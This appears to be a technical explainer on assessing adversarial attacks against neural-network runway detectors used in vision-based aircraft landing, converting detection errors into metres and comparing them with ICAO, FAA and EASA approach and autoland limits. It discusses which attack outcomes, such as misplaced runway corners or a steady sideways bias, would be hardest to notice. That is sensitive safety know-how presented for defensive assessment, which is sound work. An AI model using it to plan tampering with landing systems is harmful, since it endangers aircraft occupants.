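# How large a runway-detection error matters: judging attacks on landing vision by approach accuracy requirements

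## The final approach, the landing categories and camera guidance

Vision-based landing uses a camera and image-recognition software to work out where an aircraft is relative to the runway ahead. Aircraft makers and research institutes are developing such systems to supplement, and in some places replace, the radio and satellite signals that airliners use to land today. The software is a neural network, a program that learns its task from labelled examples, and a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong. Researchers who test runway detectors against such changes usually report detection scores or errors in pixels. A safety assessor cannot judge from those figures alone whether the aircraft would land badly, because that depends on how many metres the error moves the aircraft from its intended path, at what height, and how much room it has there.

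### The last few kilometres

On an instrument approach, the crew follow guidance signals instead of the view outside. Several kilometres before the runway, the aircraft lines up with the extended centre line and starts down a straight path, usually sloping at 3 degrees. The path passes about 15 m above the threshold, where the part of the runway usable for landing begins. Just before touchdown, the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. The wheels should then meet the runway in the touchdown zone, a stretch beyond the threshold meant for first contact.

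At most large airports, the two radio beams of the instrument landing system (ILS) mark out this path. The localizer, sent from an antenna beyond the far end of the runway, gives sideways guidance. The glide path, sent from an antenna beside the runway, gives vertical guidance. Receivers on board measure the aircraft's angle from each beam, so the same reading means a smaller distance off the path as the aircraft gets closer to the antenna.

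Satellite navigation can replace the beams if an augmentation system supplies corrections, broadcast either by satellite over a wide region or by a transmitter at the airport. Airliners also carry inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own motion, and a radar altimeter, which measures height by timing radio echoes from the ground. The altimeter matters most in the flare (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *How aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway*).

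On most approaches these signals guide the crew only part of the way down. At the decision height, the crew must abandon the approach and climb away (a go-around) unless they can see the required visual reference. The *Manual of All-Weather Operations* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, adds that the pilot should have had that reference in view long enough to assess the aircraft's position and how it is changing. ICAO sorts approaches into three categories by decision height and runway visual range, the distance over which a pilot on the centre line can see the runway's markings or lights.

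| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 60 m (200 ft) or higher | 550 m or more (or a visibility of 800 m or more) |
| II | Below 60 m, down to 30 m (100 ft) | 300 m or more |
| III | Below 30 m, or none | Below 300 m, or no limit |

Older documents split Category III into IIIA, IIIB and IIIC, but the manual's current edition, the fifth, removed these subcategories. When an attack paper compares its results with "Category IIIA", the assessor therefore needs to know which decision height the label stands for.

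The limits in the table can vary. An aircraft with extra equipment may qualify for lower limits without changing category, and ICAO describes a special-approval form of Category I with a decision height of 45 m and a visual range of 400 m. In general, better guidance and control allow a lower decision height. The guidance accuracy required for each category is specified separately.

### The reference approach

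A 10 m error that is trivial far from the runway is serious over the threshold, so the worked examples use a fixed geometry. The reference approach assumes a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, a 3-degree path that crosses the threshold at a height of 15 m, a ground speed of 70 m/s (about 136 knots), and a localizer antenna 300 m past the far end of the runway. A 3-degree path drops 5.24 m for every 100 m flown, so the distance to the threshold is the height minus 15 m, divided by 0.0524.

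| Height above threshold | Distance to threshold | Time to threshold | Distance to localizer antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 5,440 m | 78 s | 8,740 m |
| 60 m | 860 m | 12 s | 4,160 m |
| 30 m | 290 m | 4 s | 3,590 m |
| 15 m | 0 m | 0 s | 3,300 m |

The aircraft sinks 3.7 m each second and, without a flare, would touch the runway about 290 m past the threshold. On the centre line, it has 22.5 m of runway on each side. These are approximate figures for a medium-sized jet, calculated as if the aircraft were a single point. On a real airliner, the pilot's eyes, the antennas and the wheels cross the threshold at different heights.

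At a height of 60 m, the near corners of the runway are about 860 m ahead and the far corners about 3,860 m, yet Category I permits an approach in a visual range of 550 m. A pilot in that weather may see the approach lights, which stand in front of the threshold, and continue. A visible-light camera that needs the runway's corners would probably see none of them. It could therefore meet Category I accuracy and still be useless in the worst weather that Category I allows, unless an infrared or other sensor extended its range.

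### Three kinds of error

Navigation system error is the difference between where the guidance places the aircraft and where it is. Flight technical error is how far the pilot or autopilot deviates from the commanded path, as measured by the guidance. Total system error is the aircraft's actual distance from the intended path, and it combines the other two.

Suppose a camera system estimates the aircraft's position 5 m too far to the left. The autopilot steers right until the indicated deviation is zero, and the aircraft then flies 5 m right of the centre line while every display that depends on the camera reads zero. The navigation system error is 5 m, the flight technical error is zero and the total error is 5 m. If a gust then pushes the aircraft until the display shows it 3 m right of the centre line, the total error becomes 8 m. If the gust instead pushes it until the display shows it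 3 m left, the total error is 2 m.

Flight technical error tends to swing from side to side as the autopilot corrects it. An error caused by an attack on the camera may keep the same sign for many seconds, and the autopilot cannot correct this bias because it is already in the autopilot's input. The total error is what matters for landing. According to ICAO, where obstacles do not set the limit, the performance of the total system determines how low a crew may descend without seeing anything outside.

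### How a camera estimates position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a public collection of runway images for training and testing detectors, describes a three-stage design from Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds neural-network avionics. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates key features inside it, typically the runway's four corners. A geometric calculation, which need not involve machine learning, then converts the corners into the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation).

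Some designs merge the first two stages. Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested one such pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*. A single network produces candidate boxes, a confidence score for each, and the corners. The software then keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

The last stage is where pixels become metres. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, set it out as follows. The software holds the real-world coordinates of the four corners and the optical properties of the camera, so for any supposed pose it can calculate where the corners ought to appear in the image. It then searches for the pose that brings the calculated corners closest to the ones the network found. "Closest" here means the smallest sum, over all corners, of

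(observed pixel coordinate − calculated pixel coordinate)² ÷ variance of the observation.

Dividing by the variance reduces the influence of corners that the network locates poorly. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates. There are six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, or only the three for position if other instruments supply the orientation.

Errors at each stage carry into the next, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) stresses this dependence for the detection stage in particular. The relation between pixels and metres is also non-linear, so a small shift in a detected corner can move the estimated position a long way. An error in a corner's stored coordinates distorts the solution much as a misplaced pixel does. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of the world's runway corners was usually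 wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its markings.

The LARD 2.0 test images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, have a 60-degree field of view and assume good weather. They cover the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold. At 280 m, an aircraft on the reference approach is just under 30 m high, and 30 m is the lowest decision height in Category II. Scores on these images therefore don't measure how well a detector works in the last four seconds before the threshold or during the flare.

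### What an adversarial attack does to it

An adversarial attack is a change to the scene in front of the camera, or to the image data on board, chosen to make the network's output wrong. Papers differ in the access and knowledge they assume the attacker has. An attacker needs access to the aircraft to alter the image data, but not to place an object near a runway. Some papers also assume the attacker fully knows the network's internal workings, while others assume only the ability to observe its outputs.

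The consequences also differ. If the network reports no runway, the aircraft loses camera guidance, but the system can announce the loss. If the network detects the wrong object, most obviously a parallel runway, it guides the aircraft to the wrong place. According to Bougacha and colleagues, 80% of commercial traffic is at airports with two or more runways. If the network finds the right runway but misplaces its corners, the resulting position may look plausible. This last outcome needs the closest attention for landing accuracy, because the crew has no obvious sign that they should stop relying on the camera.

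Theau and Ducoffe tested robustness without an attacker. They rotated landing images and altered their contrast, within ranges that banking and changing light could produce, and searched for the worst combination. Random sampling did better than the standard attack method, which follows the network's gradients towards larger errors. A worst case published from a gradient-based search may therefore understate the true one.

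Their safety criterion shows why an assessor has to convert results before using them. They counted a breach only when the estimated position was more than 1,000 m from the true one, with all three directions combined in a single distance. On the reference approach, an aircraft at a height of 60 m is less than 1,000 m from the runway threshold. A sideways error of 50 m is enough to put the aircraft beside the runway, but it would not count as a breach.

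### Three roles for the camera

The effect of an error in the camera's output depends on how the aircraft uses that output. If the camera is the only source of the aircraft's position relative to the runway, the camera's error is the entire navigation system error.

When the camera is one of several sources, software blends its position estimate with satellite, inertial or ILS data. The simplest blend is a weighted average, in which a camera with a weight of 0.3 and an error of 10 m shifts the combined position by 3 m. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, developed a method that attaches a calibrated uncertainty to each runway corner, partly so that the blending software can set these weights. How well this protects against an attack depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate, because an attack that moved the corners but left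 the network's estimated uncertainty small would not reduce the camera's weight.

When a camera system is used only to advise the pilot, its output affects the aircraft's path only if the pilot acts on it. The pilot may be able to check that output against the view outside or other instruments, but there is no outside view in cloud, and a pilot who has come to trust the display may not look outside.

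Developers often describe the camera as a backup, which blurs the first two roles. Theau and Ducoffe present vision-based landing as redundancy for when satellite or ILS signals are degraded, jammed or unavailable. If those signals fail, the camera may be the only guidance left, and an assessor should then treat it as sole guidance, whatever its normal role.

### What has flown and what has approval

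Airbus has flown vision-based systems on large aircraft, first in its ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) project, which began in 2018. *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings*, a page from the Airbus innovation centre Acubed, reports that ATTOL achieved the first autonomous taxi, take-off and landing of a commercial aircraft in 2020, through automatic vision-based flight tests. FlightGlobal describes ATTOL more narrowly, as a demonstration of automatic take-off that a later project, DragonFly, extended to landing, including in low visibility. Airbus (2023) announced the DragonFly tests, on an A350-1000, in January of that year.

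None of this shows that a camera alone guided an airliner to the ground. Airbus (2026) describes ATTOL's aim as independence from ground-based equipment such as the ILS, so the aircraft could still have used onboard satellite receivers and inertial sensors. FlightGlobal also mentions "sensors and vision systems" together.

Airbus's current Vision Landing work aims to provide an "additional and independent positioning source" for pilots, aircraft or both, which puts it mainly in the second and third roles. But Airbus also wants automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment, and landing where satellite signals are denied, and those uses come close to sole guidance. In June 2026 Airbus called the technology "far from commercial certification". It had not yet made the fully automatic gate-to-gate A350 flight that is the planned end of its Optimate project.

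Daedalean flight-tested its system on light aircraft in a joint project that led to a 2022 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on neural-network landing guidance for such aircraft. Daedalean says the project aimed to evaluate a method for assuring the quality of machine learning and to assess visual landing assistance as a backup to other navigation. The report was research and gave no approval.

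A later flight came closer to using cameras as the only guidance. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Vertical that a Bell OH-58 helicopter flew a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite signals, fixing its position from terrain features alone, then used optical guidance to land. This is a maker's account of one flight, and he gave Vertical no figure for landing accuracy.

PilotEye, the product that Daedalean has put forward for certification, detects other aircraft rather than guiding landings. AIN (2025) reported that the company was working with the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on approval, which it expected by the end of 2025. In October of that year AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification. The company's head of engineering told Aerospace Testing International that it was certifying the forward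 camera for traffic, while testing visual positioning and landing-site checks with partners. Approval of PilotEye would therefore not cover landing guidance.

Regulators already approve one use of imaging sensors on approach, the enhanced flight vision system, which shows the pilot a live picture of the scene ahead, often from infrared. In an ICAO example, such a system lowers the required runway visual range from 550 m to 350 m without changing the decision height. The pilot must typically see the visual references directly from a height of 30 m down, although more advanced systems can display them all the way to touchdown. These systems have an approved advisory role in which the pilot does the recognising, so one that only displays a picture has no runway-detecting network to attack.

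None of these makers or regulators reports an approval, in any of the three roles, for guidance that a neural network computes from runway images. The FAA and EASA are still developing guidance on how to certify machine learning for safety-critical functions, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in 2026. For now, an assessor who measures a published attack against landing requirements is judging prototypes and designs, and has to state which role the camera would play.

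## The accuracy each landing category requires

Whatever the camera's role, an assessor needs a limit in metres to compare its error with. Volume I of ICAO's Annex 10, which sets standards for radio navigation aids, gives limits for the guidance airliners already use. The limits for satellite guidance apply to the position the receiver computes, while those for ILS apply mainly to the beams the ground station transmits. The same camera error can be acceptable under one set of limits but not the other.

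### Satellite guidance

The figures below are from the sixth edition of ICAO's *Aeronautical Telecommunications* (2006), as amended in 2010. APV ("approach with vertical guidance") is a satellite approach that gives the crew a descent path but meets looser requirements than Category I.

| Approach | 95% accuracy, horizontal | 95% accuracy, vertical | Alert limit, horizontal | Alert limit, vertical | Integrity risk per approach | Time to alert |
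|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APV-I | 16 m | 20 m | 40 m | 50 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 s |
| APV-II | 16 m | 8 m | 40 m | 20 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 s |
| Category I | 16 m | 4 to 6 m | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 s |

These labels come from an older classification. CAAN, Nepal's civil aviation authority, maps APV, and any Category I approach with a decision height of 75 m or more, to what ICAO now calls a 3D Type A approach.

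The 95% accuracy figure describes normal operation. At the lowest height of the approach, usually 60 m for Category I, at least 95% of position errors must be smaller than this figure. It does not limit the size of the remaining 5%.

The alert limit is the largest position error allowed before the system must warn the crew, and the time to alert is how quickly the warning must come. The integrity risk is the probability that the error passes the alert limit without a timely warning. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ means this would happen on one approach in five million. The six seconds allowed for a warning is a long time on an approach, because an aircraft on the reference approach covers 420 m and loses 22 m of height in that time.

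All of these figures assume a receiver with nominal accuracy and no failures that affect integrity, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines, whose regulations reproduce ICAO's text (CAAP, 2020). The 2 × 10⁻⁷ figure therefore excludes receiver faults. A camera system has no transmitted signal that a regulator could assess separately from the receiver, and the network under attack takes the receiver's place. A developer who borrows the satellite figures should therefore apply them to the whole camera system, including its faults.

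The vertical requirement is harder to meet than the horizontal one. CAAP's *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations Air Navigation Services (CAR-ANS) Part 6* (2025) gives the basic GPS service's 95% thresholds at an average location as 15 m horizontally and 33 m vertically. Plain GPS is therefore about accurate enough horizontally for Category I, but its vertical threshold is more than five times too large. A camera paper that reports one combined distance, as Theau and Ducoffe did, doesn't show the vertical error separately, though it matters most here.

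The table has no row for Category II or III, whose requirements ICAO still had under review in 2010. ICAO (2018) described an amendment that would let augmentation from an airport transmitter support both categories. According to CAAP, such a system must meet further requirements, beyond those in the table, before it can support landings in Category III conditions. A simple figure in metres for Category II or III is easier to find in the ILS standards.

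### Where the Category I vertical limits come from

ICAO gave the Category I vertical figures as ranges because it was translating ILS standards into terms that suited satellite navigation. CAAP's *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* reprints the explanation. Several groups derived a 95% vertical accuracy from the ILS standards and got different answers because they interpreted the standards differently. ICAO took the lowest, 4 m, as a cautious value for the bottom of the range. It proposed 6 m for the top, subject to validation.

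The vertical alert limit of 10 m matches the error that an ILS monitor would allow at a height of 60 m. The 35 m limit comes from a study of obstacle clearance. The study assumed a constant error of 35 m, high or low, throughout the final approach, and found that aircraft would still clear obstacles on the approach and in a go-around. It also assumed that the crew read their decision height from a barometric altimeter, which the navigation error does not affect.

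An aircraft can clear every obstacle and still land badly. ICAO refers to limited trials in which navigation errors below 15 m consistently led to acceptable touchdowns. With larger errors, the crew's workload could rise significantly and the safety margin could shrink, especially if the aircraft reached its decision height too close to the runway. The table shows how quickly the problem gets worse on the reference approach when a constant guidance error makes the aircraft fly too high. It gives the aircraft's position when a correct altimeter reads 60 m, and the last two columns describe a straight line from there to the normal touchdown point, flown at 70 m/s.

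| Height error | Distance to threshold | Slope to touchdown point | Descent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 m | 3.0° | 3.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 670 m | 3.6° | 4.4 m/s |
| 15 m | 570 m | 4.0° | 4.9 m/s |
| 35 m | 190 m | 7.2° | 8.8 m/s |

To salvage the landing in the last row, a pilot would have to descend more than twice as fast as normal. In its guidance, ICAO therefore calls for a safety analysis of the whole system before anyone uses a vertical alert limit above 10 m.

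The guidance also gives one acceptable way to manage the risk. In normal operation, 95% of vertical errors must be below 4 m, and the probability of an error above 10 m must be below 10⁻⁷. When something has failed, the probability of an error above 15 m must be below 10⁻⁵, including the chance of the failure and the chance that the monitors miss it.

The requirement for normal operation is stricter than keeping 95% of errors within 4 m. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with 95% of them inside 4 m. The standard deviation is then 4 ÷ 1.96 = 2.04 m, and about one error in a million exceeds 10 m, ten times the permitted rate. To meet that limit, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 1.88 m. Real detector errors may have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so demonstrating only the 95% figure shows very little about rare, large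 errors.

The horizontal alert limit gives even less protection to a landing. The reference runway extends 22.5 m either side of its centre line, so guidance with a 39 m sideways error would place the aircraft well off the runway without passing the 40 m limit. This is acceptable for Category I because ICAO relies mainly on the pilot to intervene, once the runway is in view, if a navigation error would make the landing unsafe. A camera that guides the aircraft all the way to the ground doesn't have that protection, so its developer cannot reasonably claim the 40 m limit.

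### ILS

For ILS, ICAO specifies how accurately the ground station must place each beam and how soon it must stop transmitting if a beam moves. The figures below come from ICAO's *Annex 10* (2020), except the glide path shutdown times, which come from CAAP's *Adoption of ICAO Annex 10 Volume I Amendment 92*.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer alignment at the threshold | ±10.5 m | ±7.5 m | ±3 m |
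| Localizer shift that triggers the monitor | 10.5 m | 7.5 m | 6 m |
| Longest time with localizer outside monitor limits | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Glide path angle tolerance | ±0.225° | ±0.225° | ±0.12° |
| Longest time with glide path outside monitor limits | 6 s | 2 s | 2 s |

Localizer alignment is the distance between the average course line and the runway centre line. ICAO measures it at the reference datum, the point where the glide path crosses the threshold. For Category I, an equivalent limit on the received signal applies if it is tighter. At the standard beam sensitivity that limit is 10.3 m, so it makes little difference. ICAO sets the glide path tolerance as a fraction of the angle, 7.5% for Categories I and II and 4% for Category III. The table gives this tolerance in degrees for a 3-degree path.

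ICAO also recommends a tighter Category II alignment limit of 4.5 m, which it intends new installations to meet. The Philippine text makes that limit compulsory. An assessor working on a particular airport should therefore check the national rule as well as ICAO's.

ILS guidance is angular, so these tolerances grow, in metres, with distance from the antenna. On the reference approach, a localizer course that is 10.5 m off at the threshold is 10.5 × 4,160 ÷ 3,300 = 13.2 m off where the aircraft is 60 m high. Height above the runway is very nearly proportional to the glide path angle, so a 7.5% error in the angle is a 7.5% error in height.

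| Height | Localizer, Category I | Localizer, Category II | Localizer, Category III | Glide path, Categories I and II | Glide path, Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 13.2 m | 9.5 m | 3.8 m | 4.5 m | 2.4 m |
| 30 m | 11.4 m | 8.2 m | 3.3 m | 2.3 m | 1.2 m |
| 15 m (threshold) | 10.5 m | 7.5 m | 3.0 m | 1.1 m | 0.6 m |

A camera error need not shrink in this way. If an attack kept the height estimate wrong by 3 m throughout the descent, the error would be within the Category I tolerance at 60 m but outside it at 30 m. An assessor should therefore compare the error with the tolerance at several heights, including the lowest at which the camera still guides the aircraft.

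These are limits on how far the equipment may drift before staff must adjust it. ICAO intends Category II and III localizers to reach their alignment limits only very rarely. A camera with a 3 m bias on every approach would match the Category III figure but perform worse than ICAO intends an ILS to perform.

Alignment concerns the average position of the beam. Reflections from buildings and vehicles also bend the beam to either side of that average, and ICAO limits these bends separately. According to ICAO's *Information and Material for Guidance in the Application of the Standards* (1996), the aim is that, with 95% probability, bends move a Category I aircraft less than 10 m sideways and less than 3 m vertically at a height of 30 m. For Categories II and III, the aim is less than 5 m sideways over roughly the last kilometre before the threshold, and less than 1.2 m vertically at a height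 of 15 m.

The "95%" in the bend limits is a share of time. An inspector records the beam for 20 seconds either side of a chosen point and works out how long the bends stayed within the limit. The beam can exceed the limit for 5% of those 40 seconds, or 2 seconds, and still pass. The reference aircraft flies 140 m in that time. A short attack near the threshold, where errors matter most, could therefore fit within the permitted 5%.

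ICAO also grades ILS stations by integrity. For a Level 2 station, the probability of false guidance in any one landing must be no more than 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the localizer and the same for the glide path. These add up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, the figure ICAO chose for satellite approaches to keep them consistent with ILS. Categories II and III need at least Level 3, which limits the probability for each beam to 0.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one landing in two billion.

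### Recent amendments

Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I, does not change these limits. It redefines area navigation and performance-based navigation, which concern flying along a chosen route, and adjusts the wording elsewhere to match. ICAO adopted the amendment on 25 March 2026 and it applies from 26 November 2026, according to *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), a notice from Fiji's civil aviation authority (CAAF).

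Amendments 93 and 94 are much longer. In CAAP's version, the ILS changes deal with radio frequencies, and the satellite changes add the European and Chinese constellations and new signals. An assessor should still confirm the satellite table in the current edition, because its figures date from 2010.

### Which limit suits a deliberate bias

A 95% accuracy figure is of little use for judging attacks. If an attacker misled a detector by 50 m on one approach in a thousand, the detector's 95% error over all approaches would hardly change, and its maker could truthfully report that it met the requirement. The figure is useful for establishing how well the camera works without interference, because any bias from an attack adds to that ordinary error.

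An alignment tolerance is closer to what the assessor needs, because a misaligned localizer displaces the aircraft just as a biased camera does. But the tolerance does not specify how long a larger error may last, and attacks differ greatly in how long they can sustain an error.

An alert limit covers both the size of an error and how long it lasts. It is the type of limit that best fits a deliberate bias, because ICAO designed it for faults, and a successful attack, like a fault, produces wrong guidance that nobody has yet noticed. The Category I values are harder to apply, though, because they depend on a pilot who can see where the aircraft is going.

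The localizer monitor limits avoid this difficulty for sideways errors. They limit the size of a steady shift, in metres, and how long it can last, and they become tighter as the crew's view of the runway gets worse. For a camera that steers the aircraft below the Category I decision height, the Category III limits of 6 m and 2 seconds are the most defensible of the existing standards. For height errors, the 10 m alert limit is suitable on a Category I approach that the pilot completes by eye. Below the Category I decision height, the glide path tolerance is the better guide.

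Integrity risk needs separate treatment because ICAO's probabilities describe equipment that fails by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the runway, the weather and the moment. An assessor therefore can't dismiss an attack on the grounds that dangerous errors should occur only once in five million approaches. It makes more sense to assume the attack has succeeded, then check whether the error exceeds the limit and whether a warning would come in time.

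### A steady 12 m sideways error

Suppose an attack makes the camera's position estimate wrong by a constant 12 m to one side.

| Limit | Value | Result for a 12 m bias |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite Category I, horizontal alert limit | 40 m | Within the limit, no warning needed |
| Satellite Category I, 95% horizontal accuracy | 16 m | Within the limit if other errors are small |
| ILS Category I, alignment and monitor | 10.5 m | 1.5 m over; an ILS would have to shut down within 10 s |
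| ILS Category II, alignment and monitor | 7.5 m | 4.5 m over; shutdown within 5 s |
| ILS Category III, monitor | 6 m | Twice the limit; shutdown within 2 s |
| ILS Category III, alignment | 3 m | Four times the limit |

Whether the 95% accuracy requirement is met depends on the camera's ordinary errors. The bias leaves only 4 m before the total error reaches the 16 m limit. If the ordinary sideways errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation must be under 4 ÷ 1.645 = 2.4 m for 95% of the totals to stay below 16 m. With a standard deviation of 5 m, about 21% of the totals would exceed the limit. Errors along the track also count towards horizontal accuracy and would reduce this margin further.

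For ILS Category I, whether the 12 m bias is acceptable depends on height. If the alignment tolerance is treated as an angle, it allows 13.2 m at a height of 60 m and 11.4 m at 30 m, so the bias exceeds it below about 40 m. If the attack were tested only on images from 60 m and above, the error would be within tolerance in all of them.

All these results are correct, but they apply to different operations. If a pilot takes over visually at 60 m, the satellite figures are a reasonable choice, and the bias is within them. If the camera steers the aircraft to touchdown in fog, the Category III limits apply, and the bias exceeds them by a wide margin. An assessor can learn very little from an attack paper that reports a 12 m error as "within Category I requirements" unless the paper specifies which requirement it used.

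### Limits written for cameras

The sixth edition of Annex 10, Volume I, contains specifications for ILS, precision approach radar, the microwave landing system, satellite navigation and several kinds of radio beacon, but none for cameras.

A camera-specific accuracy figure could still exist elsewhere. Before using limits borrowed from ILS or satellite guidance, an assessor should check with EASA, the FAA, and RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write technical standards for avionics. A figure from any of the four would take priority over the borrowed limits. A settled requirement for camera landing guidance seems unlikely, because EASA and the FAA have yet to finish their guidance on certifying machine learning. That doesn't rule one out, since a regulator can decide how accurate a system must be before it decides how the maker should prove it.

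Researchers have chosen their own criteria, which are hard to compare. Theau and Ducoffe's 1,000 m criterion suited a test of whether the software had failed completely. Bruvik and colleagues computed protection levels, which are familiar from satellite navigation and bound the error in flight. A protection level leads to a decision only when it is compared with an alert limit, which must come from outside their method.

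ICAO's work on satellite navigation suggests that applying one landing system's accuracy requirements to another takes care. Specialists who started from the same ILS standards could not agree on a single vertical accuracy, and ICAO noted that satellite errors behave differently from ILS errors. Camera errors differ from both because they depend on how large the runway appears in the image and how well its corners stand out. A developer who adopts an ILS or satellite figure should therefore explain why it suits a camera, including whether it depends on a pilot being able to see the runway and correct the error.

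## How much error is left once the flying is counted

Even without an attack on its camera, an aircraft is never exactly on its path. Gusts push it about, the pilot or autopilot corrects a little late, and the camera makes ordinary errors. These errors use up part of whatever limit the assessor has chosen, leaving only the remainder for any bias an attack adds.

### Adding the errors

Independent random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviations combine by root sum of squares:

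total standard deviation = √(navigation standard deviation² + flight technical standard deviation²)

If the camera's ordinary sideways errors have a standard deviation of 2 m and the flying errors 3 m, the combined standard deviation is 3.6 m, not 5 m, because the errors partly cancel. A 5 m bias adds in full, so the total errors centre on 5 m instead of zero and keep the same 3.6 m spread. If they follow a normal distribution, 95% of them fall between 2 m on one side of the centre line and 12 m on the other.

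The formula fails if the two errors are related. A gust that rolls the aircraft also tilts the camera's view, so a camera system could make its largest errors when the aircraft is furthest off its path. If the two errors always rose and fell together, their standard deviations would add up to 5 m.

Flying errors can also have a steady part. For example, an autopilot might settle slightly downwind of its intended path in a constant crosswind. An assessor should add that offset to the camera's bias and assume both act in the same direction, because an attacker can wait for a suitable wind.

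### How closely aircraft follow their guidance

The best current source of figures for flight technical error is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026), which covers Category II and III equipment. It states the permitted deviations in terms of the current, in microamps, that drives the pilot's deviation needle. The needle reaches the end of its scale at 150 microamps.

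Below a height of 300 ft (about 90 m), the aircraft must stay within 25 microamps of the indicated course 95% of the time. Vertically, the 95% limit is 35 microamps or 12 ft, whichever is greater. Above that height, the limits are 50 microamps sideways and 75 vertically. The table converts these limits to metres on the reference approach using ICAO's standard beam sensitivities, which an assessor should confirm for the runway being assessed.

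| Height | Permitted sideways deviation | Permitted vertical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 57 m | 14 m |
| 60 m | 22 m | 3.7 m |
| 30 m | 19 m | 3.7 m |
| 15 m (threshold) | 18 m | None given once the flare begins |

The tracking rule allows large sideways errors. If an aircraft used the whole allowance at the threshold, its sideways position would have a standard deviation of about 9 m, and its outer wheels would come within about a metre of the runway edge, or cross it, on roughly 6% of landings. The touchdown limits are much stricter, so aircraft that meet them must fly far more accurately near the ground than the tracking rule requires.

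The FAA measures these deviations from the *indicated* path, so the limits cover only flight technical error and exclude any bias in the camera.

The tracking figures are also the same whether an autopilot flies or a pilot follows a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Actual accuracy differs, with an autopilot generally expected to hold the path most tightly and a pilot flying by hand from the deviation needles least tightly. Pilots also differ from each other, so the FAA requires applicants to include individual pilot performance when they assess a manually flown system.

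An assessor should ask the aircraft's maker for deviations recorded on real approaches, in the control mode that the attack scenario assumes, instead of treating the permitted maximum as a measurement. Such records should exist, because one test method the FAA accepts for tracking uses at least 20 approaches. Without them, the assessor has to try several assumed values, as in the worked example below.

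### Touchdown limits for automatic landing

An automatic landing system has to put the aircraft down inside a defined area of runway. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) and the FAA guidance set almost identical limits, and both assume a runway 45 m wide, the same as the reference runway.

| Outcome at touchdown | Highest probability, normal variation | Highest probability, one adverse condition |
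|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m (200 ft) past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ beyond 823 m (2,700 ft) | 10⁻⁵ beyond 914 m (3,000 ft) |
| Outer wheel more than 21.3 m (70 ft) from the centre line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load at the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The middle column is the average risk when wind, weight, beam quality and all other conditions vary as they do in service. An outer wheel may therefore go more than 21.3 m from the runway centreline on no more than one landing in a million. At 21.3 m, the wheel is still on the runway but only 1.2 m from the edge. The FAA applies the same limit during the landing roll, so a bias that persists after touchdown still matters if the camera also steers the aircraft on the ground.

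These figures are current. The FAA issued its guidance on 20 May 2026 and the same day cancelled its *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), which older attack papers may still cite. The new document converts 3,000 ft to 900 m in one place and 1,000 m in another, so the figures in feet are safer to use.

The two regulators define the last column differently. EASA applies it when one variable, such as the wind, stays at its worst value while the rest vary normally. EASA also lets an applicant use these higher probabilities when assessing a particular runway, because many of the conditions are then known. The FAA applies the column to landings guided by satellite and an airport transmitter, when a fault has caused an undetected error.

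The FAA's version nearly describes a successful attack. An applicant may not argue that the fault is rare, and may count only the chance that monitoring detects it. The FAA also allows the applicant to treat the error as a bias lasting the whole approach and landing, since that is the worst case. The FAA did not have attackers in mind, but an assessor can apply the same test to a successful attack and require the chance of a bad touchdown to stay below one in 100,000.

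Both sets of limits can apply to a camera. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) defines an automatic landing system to include all its sensors, so the error of a camera that steers the landing counts towards the touchdown result. The FAA wrote its criteria around ILS and satellite landing systems, but they also allow an applicant to establish the flight path by sensing the runway's surface, lights or markings, if they can show that this works.

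### A sideways bias, worked through

The limit applies to the outer wheel, so the aircraft's centre can stray less. If the outer edge of the wheels is 4.3 m from the aircraft's centre, the centre can stray up to 21.3 − 4.3 = 17 m.

If the sideways touchdown errors follow a normal distribution and the system only just meets the limit, their standard deviation is 17 ÷ 4.89 = 3.5 m, because one value in a million lies more than 4.89 standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides. This figure covers all the random variation in the landing, which comes from the camera's ordinary errors, the flying and the wind.

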